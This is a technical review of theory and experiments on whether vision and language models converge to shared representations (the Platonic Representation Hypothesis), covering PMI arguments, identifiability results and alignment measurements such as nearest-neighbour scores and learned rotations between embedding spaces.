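These numbers cannot be inner products of vectors from a single encoder, because the squared length of f(dog) + f(bird) would be 2 × 0.47 − 2 × 0.92 = −0.89, and a squared length cannot be negative. Adding a constant c to every entry raises this squared length by 4c, so c must be at least 0.22. At c = 0.22, the inner products are 0.69 and −0.69, and a single number can represent each event, 0.83 for the dog and −0.83 for the bird. A larger c requires a second dimension but leaves the distance between the two representations at 1.67.

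InfoNCE does not determine c. A loss that classifies one pair at a time sets c to the logarithm of the ratio of genuine pairs to random pairs in training. A single encoder could then reach the optimum only if training used at least five genuine pairs for every four random ones, unless the model also learned a constant to add to its scores.

In some worlds, no value of the constant c works. If dogs and birds usually alternated, with a joint probability of 0.4 for each mixed pair and 0.1 for each matching pair, the squared distance between the two events would have to be −2.77 for every c, but a squared distance can't be negative.

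### When images distinguish more than text

Suppose the photographs distinguish gulls from pigeons, while the text only ever says "bird". Gulls and pigeons each have probability 0.25, and each tends to appear near its own kind:

| Pair | Joint probability | PMI for images | PMI for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Dog, gull (or dog, pigeon) | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Gull, gull (or pigeon, pigeon) | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
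| Gull, pigeon | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.47 |

The text encoder maps gulls and pigeons to the same vector, so no function of the text representation can separate them. The image encoder places them 1.48 apart. The distance between dogs and birds also no longer matches exactly, since it is 1.67 in the text representation but 1.62 in the image representation, measured to the midpoint between gulls and pigeons. A linear map and a shift can turn the image vectors into the text vectors, but the map has to merge the gull and pigeon vectors and stretch the remaining distance, which a rotation cannot do.

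The extra detail causes this mismatch only because it affects which events occur together. If a gull were as likely to appear near a pigeon as near another gull, all the PMIs among birds would be 0.47. The image encoder would then give gulls and pigeons the same vector, and the two modalities would still agree.

### How the argument differs from the theorem

| | Linear identifiability theorem | Shared-optimum argument |
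|---|---|---|
| What must be equal | the models' probabilities, for the same inputs and outputs | the co-occurrence statistics of the events |
| Encoders | f and g may be different | one encoder for both members of a pair |
| Remaining freedom | any invertible linear map | rotation or reflection, and possibly a shift |
| Richness condition | representations and unembedding differences span d dimensions | PMI plus a constant can be written as inner products |
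| Assumption about the data | none beyond equal predictions | one-to-one observation of shared events |

The proof by Roeder and colleagues starts from the equation p(y | x) = p′(y | x), which has no meaning if x is a photograph for one model and a sentence for the other. Captioned photographs would pair the inputs, but a language model predicts tokens and an image model does not, so we still could not compare their probabilities.

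If observation is one-to-one, we can remove this obstacle by relabeling every photograph and every description with its event. Both contrastive models then have the same inputs and outputs and, at the optimum, give the same probabilities. If they also have the same width and meet the diversity condition, the theorem gives f′ = A f. As shown earlier, A is a rotation or reflection if each model uses one encoder for both members of a pair.

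### Imperfect and varied observations

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly requires one-to-one observation. Words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture probably cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker claim, that agreement can rise only to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model.

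As a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths. The representations of longer summaries agreed better with those of the images. This fits the proposed limit, but they averaged each text's representation over its tokens, so the longer summaries may have agreed better simply because their averages were more stable.

The requirement that an event always look the same is stronger than necessary. Suppose that people describe an event in various ways and that the two descriptions in a pair are worded independently. If x describes a and x′ describes b, then

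P(x, x′) = P(a, b) p(x | a) p(x′ | b), P(x) = P(a) p(x | a) and P(x′) = P(b) p(x′ | b).

The factors for wording cancel in the PMI, so PMI(x, x′) = PMI(a, b). This requires each description to identify the event it describes, and real captions often do not.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove similar results for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These models learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors from all becoming equal. Under idealised conditions, the representations of JEPAs trained on different modalities agree up to a rotation if the two views are separate observations of one scene, such as two captions. Two crops of one photograph, however, also share its lighting and camera angle. When crops preserve such details better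 than the weakest scene feature the encoder has room for, the encoder uses at least one dimension for the details, and no text encoder can match that dimension.

### Different statistics in text and images

Even if photographs and sentences recorded events perfectly, people might photograph and write about different ones. The PMIs would then differ between the modalities. Balestriero and LeCun bound the resulting error for JEPAs whose k coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let K be the table with entries P(a, b)/√(P(a)P(b)) in one modality and K′ the same table in the other. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

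2√2 ‖K − K′‖ / δ,

where δ is the gap between the weakest direction that the second encoder keeps and the strongest one that it drops. The norm here is the square root of the sum of squared entries. When ‖K − K′‖ equals δ, the bound is 2.8. For k = 1 this tells us nothing, because the representations themselves have a root-mean-square size of 1. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error was never more than 18% of the bound.

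Huh and colleagues used colour to test whether co-occurrence in images and in text leads to similar representations. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs and converted the resulting PMIs into a three-dimensional layout. They also made layouts of this kind from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three layouts roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour.

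This is good evidence that text and images contain related information about colour, but the mechanism may differ from the one in the proof. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours because surfaces and lighting change gradually. Words for similar colours may occur near each other for a different reason. Colour can also be described with only three dimensions, so the test doesn't show that the statistics match for more complex events.

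### Width and the optimum

Huh and colleagues prove that a single encoder can represent the PMI exactly, up to a constant, if the world is smooth enough. Their condition is that the PMIs between different events are never positive and lie within δ of one another, and that every event satisfies

P(a, a) / P(a)² ≥ ρ e^(Nδ),

where N is the number of events and log ρ is the lower end of the range of those PMIs.

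This condition is very restrictive. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely events, and half of the events near any given one are repeats of it. The left-hand side is then 500 and ρ is about 0.5, so δ can be at most about 0.007. All pairs of different events would need nearly the same PMI, which leaves almost no structure for a representation to capture. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the researchers expect it can be relaxed. They also point out that models can converge without representing the PMI exactly.

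Representing N events exactly may require almost N dimensions, so encoders with fewer dimensions may learn different approximations, as noted for CLIP. Finite vectors also cannot reach the optimum if some pairs of events never occur together, because the PMI of those pairs is minus infinity.

Three hypotheses about scale provide the reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting real models to approach a common solution:

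- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general training leaves fewer options.
- A larger model is more likely to contain the best solution among the functions it can express.
- Deep networks prefer simple solutions, and larger ones have a stronger preference.

These are plausible reasons for models to become more alike, but none of them determines the geometry of their representations. Two language models could solve every task equally well and still have representations related by a matrix that changes distances. The earlier results on approximate agreement also show that a loss very close to the minimum does not guarantee similar representations.

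### From contrastive learners to language models

The proof covers models trained to match one observation with another, but most language models are trained to predict the next token. This training compares texts with tokens but never compares two texts, so the optimum does not fix the inner product of two texts' representations. As Balestriero and LeCun also note, two optimal models can still differ by an invertible linear map, although a final normalisation such as RMSNorm can restrict which maps are possible.

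Huh and colleagues reply that practical predictive models also learn co-occurrence relations, and they cite the theorem by Roeder and colleagues in support. The theorem supports this for relations between texts and tokens, but it doesn't establish that distances between texts match distances between photographs.

Changing the contrastive loss can alter the geometry too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare InfoNCE with another common loss, the spectral contrastive loss, in a simple world with finitely many inputs. Under their assumptions, and after scaling every vector to length 1, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

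2(1 − exp(−D/(2τ)))

under the spectral loss, where τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but no rotation relates the two representations. Changing only the temperature of InfoNCE rescales all the distances equally.

Balestriero and LeCun suggest another reason why language models might align poorly with vision. The start of a document and its continuation share the author's style as well as the subject, so a model may use some of its dimensions for style. They call this a prediction to test, because their theorem does not cover next-token training. In their experiments, text encoders trained to match captions of the same image aligned better with image encoders than next-token predictors trained on the same text did.

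*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also leaves open how much agreement there is to explain. Its highest score between vision and language models was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it does not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which Isola also co-authored, describes the extent of convergence as unclear and the agreement across modalities as mostly coarse.

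### Agreement about what?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the endpoint of convergence as a representation of the probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether models converge on reality itself, objecting that a probability distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a fair criticism of the looser statements of the hypothesis. The proof has a more specific endpoint, the table of PMIs, which summarises how pairs of events occur together and omits everything else about their distribution.

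*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network's internal state occurs whenever the network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a fox at dusk. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or fox at dusk". Finding the same correlations in a second network does not settle the question. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that labels the observations, with no further physical meaning. On this reading, the proof is about whether models agree, not whether they recover the causes behind the data.

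### Agreement produced by the training algorithm

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. In the theorem, two such networks learn to predict the same noisy outputs y from different versions of the input, Z₁x and Z₂x, where the invertible matrices Z₁ and Z₂ represent two modalities. The networks may differ in width and depth, and fixed matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of each architecture.

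In this setting the optimum does not determine the representation. Between any two layers we can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse without changing the output, so most optimal networks do not agree up to a rotation. The agreement comes from SGD, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. To a first approximation, SGD with a small learning rate η minimises

average loss + η × (average squared length of the gradient for one example).

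It therefore favours the networks with the smallest gradients among those with the lowest loss. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one such network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

A two-layer network with two inputs illustrates this. Let the inputs and the noise be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let the correct output be (4x₁, x₂) plus noise. The first layer could multiply x₁ by 4, giving the representation (4x₁, x₂), or each layer could multiply it by 2, giving (2x₁, x₂). Both networks have the same loss, but the gradient term is 152 for the first and 80 for the second. The second network has the smallest gradient term possible at that loss, and its representation is unique up to rotation.

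If we train a second network on the inputs x₁ and 3x₂, minimising its gradient term gives 1.5 times (2x₁, x₂), so the two networks agree up to rotation and scale. If we replace the gradient term with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the first network still learns (2x₁, x₂) but the second learns (2x₁, 1.73x₂), and no rotation or change of scale relates the two representations.

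Shi and colleagues found that weight decay makes distances agree across training runs of a linear autoencoder. This does not contradict the example, because their networks all received the same inputs. Weight decay can lead to the same solution in every run on one dataset and still lead to different solutions for two versions of that dataset.

Ziyin and Chuang list five other things that can break the agreement:

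- training with infinitely small steps, which preserves differences between the initial weights
- applying different transformations to the outputs that the two networks must predict
- stopping at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum
- giving each network features that the other does not receive
- a solution so sensitive to changes in the weights that SGD cannot settle there.

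The condition on outputs severely limits what the theorem can explain about vision and language, since an image model and a language model normally predict different things. Real images and captions are also not linear functions of each other. The proof identifies the minimum of an approximate objective and does not show that SGD reaches it. Still, the theorem shows that a training algorithm can produce agreement that the loss alone does not require. Ziyin and Chuang point out that none of the three hypotheses about scale explains this result, because all the optimal networks compute the same function and have the same capacity.

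### Shared structure above the level of words

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, offer an explanation designed for next-token prediction. They generate 16-token sentences from a tree in which each symbol expands into two others, over four levels. Two artificial languages share the rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree and no tokens in common.

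The best possible predictor works upwards from the tokens it has seen, estimating the hidden symbols at each level, and then works back down to predict the next token. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, the early and late layers handle features specific to one language, and the middle layers contain the shared symbols. The representations of a sentence and its translation should then be most similar in the middle layers. They should not be identical even there, because the network still needs the language-specific details to choose a token.

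Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial languages, including pairs in which each transformer learned only one language. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels. This account explains partial agreement in inner layers, which neither the identifiability theorem nor the PMI argument covers. It assumes that the data share a hierarchy and that each layer encodes its estimates linearly. The researchers extend it to images and captions only by analogy.

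## Measured convergence between vision, language and embedding models

The theory gives reasons for different kinds of models to agree, but how much they agree has to be measured. Researchers have checked whether two models place the same items close together, and have fitted maps from one model's vectors to another's. Only fitted maps test linear equivalence directly, but most of the debate about convergence relies on counts of the nearest neighbours that an item has in both models.

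### Counting shared neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment compares an image model with a language model on a set of n captioned pictures. For each picture, we list the k pictures with the closest vectors in the image model and the k captions with the closest vectors to its caption in the language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all n pictures.

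Suppose each model represents an item by a single number. The image model places a dog at 0, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a car at 7 and a lorry at 8. The language model places the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the car at 3, the lorry at 4 and the wolf at 9. With k = 2:

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | lorry, car | 0 |
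| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, car | 1 |
| Car | lorry, cat | lorry, cat | 2 |
| Lorry | car, cat | car, cat | 2 |

The models share six neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement.

Two representations can have a high score without being linearly related. For example, items at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as items at 0, 1 and 10, but no affine map turns the first set into the second. Linearly related representations can still have a low score, because a linear map can change which points are nearest. The point (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but tripling the first coordinate makes (0, 2) the closer point.

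### The original measurements

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k to 10. They compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision transformers trained in several ways. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, matched language models most closely, but fine-tuning them on image labels weakened the match. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

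The top score of 0.16 means that the models shared 1.6 out of 10 neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.1 neighbours for a single pair of layers, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

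These results are evidence only that the models share neighbourhoods. The dataset was also too small to test a linear map for the larger models, whose vectors have more than 1,024 numbers.

### Calibrating the scores

More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties can raise a similarity score by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. After each shuffle, they recompute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest. If τ is the value that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, an observed score T becomes

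(T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

For example, a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 falls to 0.17, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure of alignment with vision correlated with the language models' ability:

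| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues found no alignment after calibration when they used a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby items. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They found the same pattern for video models. They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

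The calibrated results are evidence against distances becoming more similar across models. They are weaker evidence about linear maps, because CKA, Procrustes distance and SVCCA (whose trend also disappeared after calibration) can all miss a linear relation.

### Larger and less closely paired datasets

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour of a car picture might be a car photographed from the same angle for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

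For the vision model DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the task was still possible.

The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the dataset's size, about the same proportion as the 10 neighbours out of 1,024 in the original test. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories. Similarly, the trend with language ability disappeared among a million pictures at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000.

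This result supports shared neighbourhoods only at a coarse scale. An approximate linear map is still possible, because a modest error in the map could change which 10 of 15 million items are closest. But the error would have to be larger between vision and language models than between models of the same modality, which did much better on the same test.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models, using 55 models in all. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average alignment did. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on text prediction.

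Many captions can fit the same real image, and vice versa. When the researchers added generated images for each caption, or generated captions for each image, the scores fell. They consider this a flaw in the measure, because the score depends on the number of items in each modality as well as on how the models arrange them.

To see what the modalities share, the researchers used a language model to write detailed captions for ImageNet photographs, then ranked all the distances between items in each representation. The correlation between the vision and language rankings was only 51–58% as high as between two vision models. When measured with CKA, which gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, similarity was 83–92% as high. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. Agreement was highest when the researchers kept three principal components of each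 representation, and it fell as they added the rest.

They interpret this as shared coarse structure with different fine structure. One of their results fits this interpretation less well. When they ranked distances only within each ImageNet class, the agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, which is higher than for the full ranking.

### A reply about captions

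Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that noisy captions hide the trend in newer models. They tested 21 language models against DINOv3, a more recent vision model. The correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with DOCCI, a set of detailed human-written captions. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlation. When they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone did not explain the difference. Alignment did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

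Absolute scores were also higher with good captions. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. These pairs even scored higher than CLIP's own image and text encoders, which suggests that the score doesn't measure how well a model connects the two modalities.

Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions of each representation preserved most of the agreement on the Wikipedia data, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Full linear equivalence would require many more than 100. The scores were highest in later layers but never in the final layer, which is the one the identifiability theorem covers.

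The reply answers the objection about newer models better than the one about dataset size. Its main tests again use 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support the claim that models share neighbourhoods at a coarse scale, which Koepke and colleagues accept.

The training objective can also matter more than model size. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters that aligned better with vision than next-token predictors 660 times larger.

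### Translating between text embedding models

A text embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates one model's vectors into another's. It starts with a million vectors from each model, with no text embedded by both.

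One small network maps each model's vectors into a shared space, and another maps them back out into either model's space. Training combines several goals:

- Other networks try to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector mapped into the shared space and back to its own should also survive.
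- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

In their main tests, Jha and colleagues translated between five text embedding models. Three of them were built on the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors were already similar enough to match almost perfectly without translation. The informative results come from the other pairs and from separate tests with CLIP. The table shows how often the correct vector was the closest one to the translation:

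| Texts | Candidates | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, translated into CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Questions and answers, translated from CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% with a million vectors from the source model to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

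The average cosine between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but a high average cosine is weak evidence of accurate translation. All the vectors from one model share a large common component, so even mismatched vectors have a high cosine. For one pair of models, a baseline that found almost no correct matches had the same average cosine as vec2vec, 0.83.

The translator is a nonlinear network, so its success does not show that a linear map would work. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) obtained similar or better accuracy with a linear map. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by comparing the similarities among their centres. It fits a rotation to the resulting approximate pairs, then repeatedly re-pairs the vectors and updates the map by averaging the old and new rotations, so the final matrix is only approximately a rotation. The method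 took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the resulting map found the correct match among 8,192 candidates 96–100% of the time.

This is evidence for a global linear map, but only an approximate one. After each model's average vector was subtracted, the cosine between translations and their targets was only 0.49 to 0.71. At a cosine of 0.6, the translation accounts for 36% of the target's squared length. The target can still be the translation's closest match, because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions usually have cosines near zero. A general linear map fitted to true pairs might do better, since Dar used no pairs and kept his map close to a rotation.

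### One rotation for pictures and captions

The theory makes a sharper prediction for CLIP-type models because their vectors have length 1. If two such models have the same optimal scores and sufficiently varied inputs, their vectors should differ by a single rotation or reflection, which is the same for images and captions. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two versions of CLIP trained on different data. They also compared CLIP with SigLIP and with FLAVA, two other image-text models.

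Training on different data need not change the optimal scores. Suppose each dataset keeps a picture x with weight u(x) and a caption y with weight v(y). If the average weight of a picture's captions is the same for every picture, and the average weight of a caption's pictures is the same for every caption, the weights cancel in the ratio

p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)),

apart from a constant factor. The PMI then changes only by a constant. A filter that kept only captions that matched their pictures well would violate this assumption.

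Gupta and colleagues fitted an orthogonal matrix to the two models' vectors for photographs of pets. Applying it raised the average cosine between matching image vectors from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. The same matrix, fitted without any text, also brought the models' caption vectors close together. A matrix fitted to 10–15 breeds worked nearly as well on the remaining breeds, and one fitted to pets also worked on a dataset of other objects.

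The researchers subtracted the first model's average vector before rotating and then added the second model's, using separate averages for pictures and captions. The exact theorem allows no such shifts, so the match differs slightly from the one it predicts. Adding the second model's average also raises the cosine, as with the text embeddings. But the shifts barely affected whether a mapped vector was closest to the right class.

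General linear maps and small nonlinear networks fitted the images more closely than the rotation did, but they worked badly on captions. A general linear map should fail here because, by the rule for unembeddings, if A maps one model's image vectors to the other's, the map for captions is A⁻ᵀ, which equals A only when A is orthogonal. The failure therefore does not rule out a general linear relation with A⁻ᵀ applied to the captions.

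This finding is the best evidence here for a global linear map, and specifically for one close to a rotation. The models were trained in similar ways on the same two modalities, though, and the main tests measure only whether the map preserves classes, not fine distinctions within them.

### Linear maps between language and vision

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted maps between language models and image classifiers trained without text. For each word or image class, they computed the direction in a chosen layer that most increases the model's score for that output, averaged over many inputs. They compared these directions rather than representations of pictures and captions. A change of coordinates A in that layer multiplies the directions by A⁻ᵀ, as it does unembeddings.

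They fitted each map to fewer than 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. They then added the mapped direction for a class to the receiving model's activations and measured how much its score rose relative to those of other classes:

| Direction added | Language model to image classifier | Image classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped by a rotation | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Mapped by the best linear map | 3.68 | 3.66 |
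| The receiving model's own | 13.5 | 15.7 |

The rotation worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, while maps fitted to shuffled names had almost no effect. This supports a global linear map between modalities, but only a partial one, because even the best linear map achieved about a quarter of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related classes, which fits the evidence that vision and language share broad categories more than fine detail. There were too few names to determine a full linear map for a typical language model, so a larger set of shared concepts might give a better one.

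Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. These are the vision models whose neighbours matched those of language models in the earlier tests, so shared neighbourhoods do not guarantee that two models use their representations in the same way.
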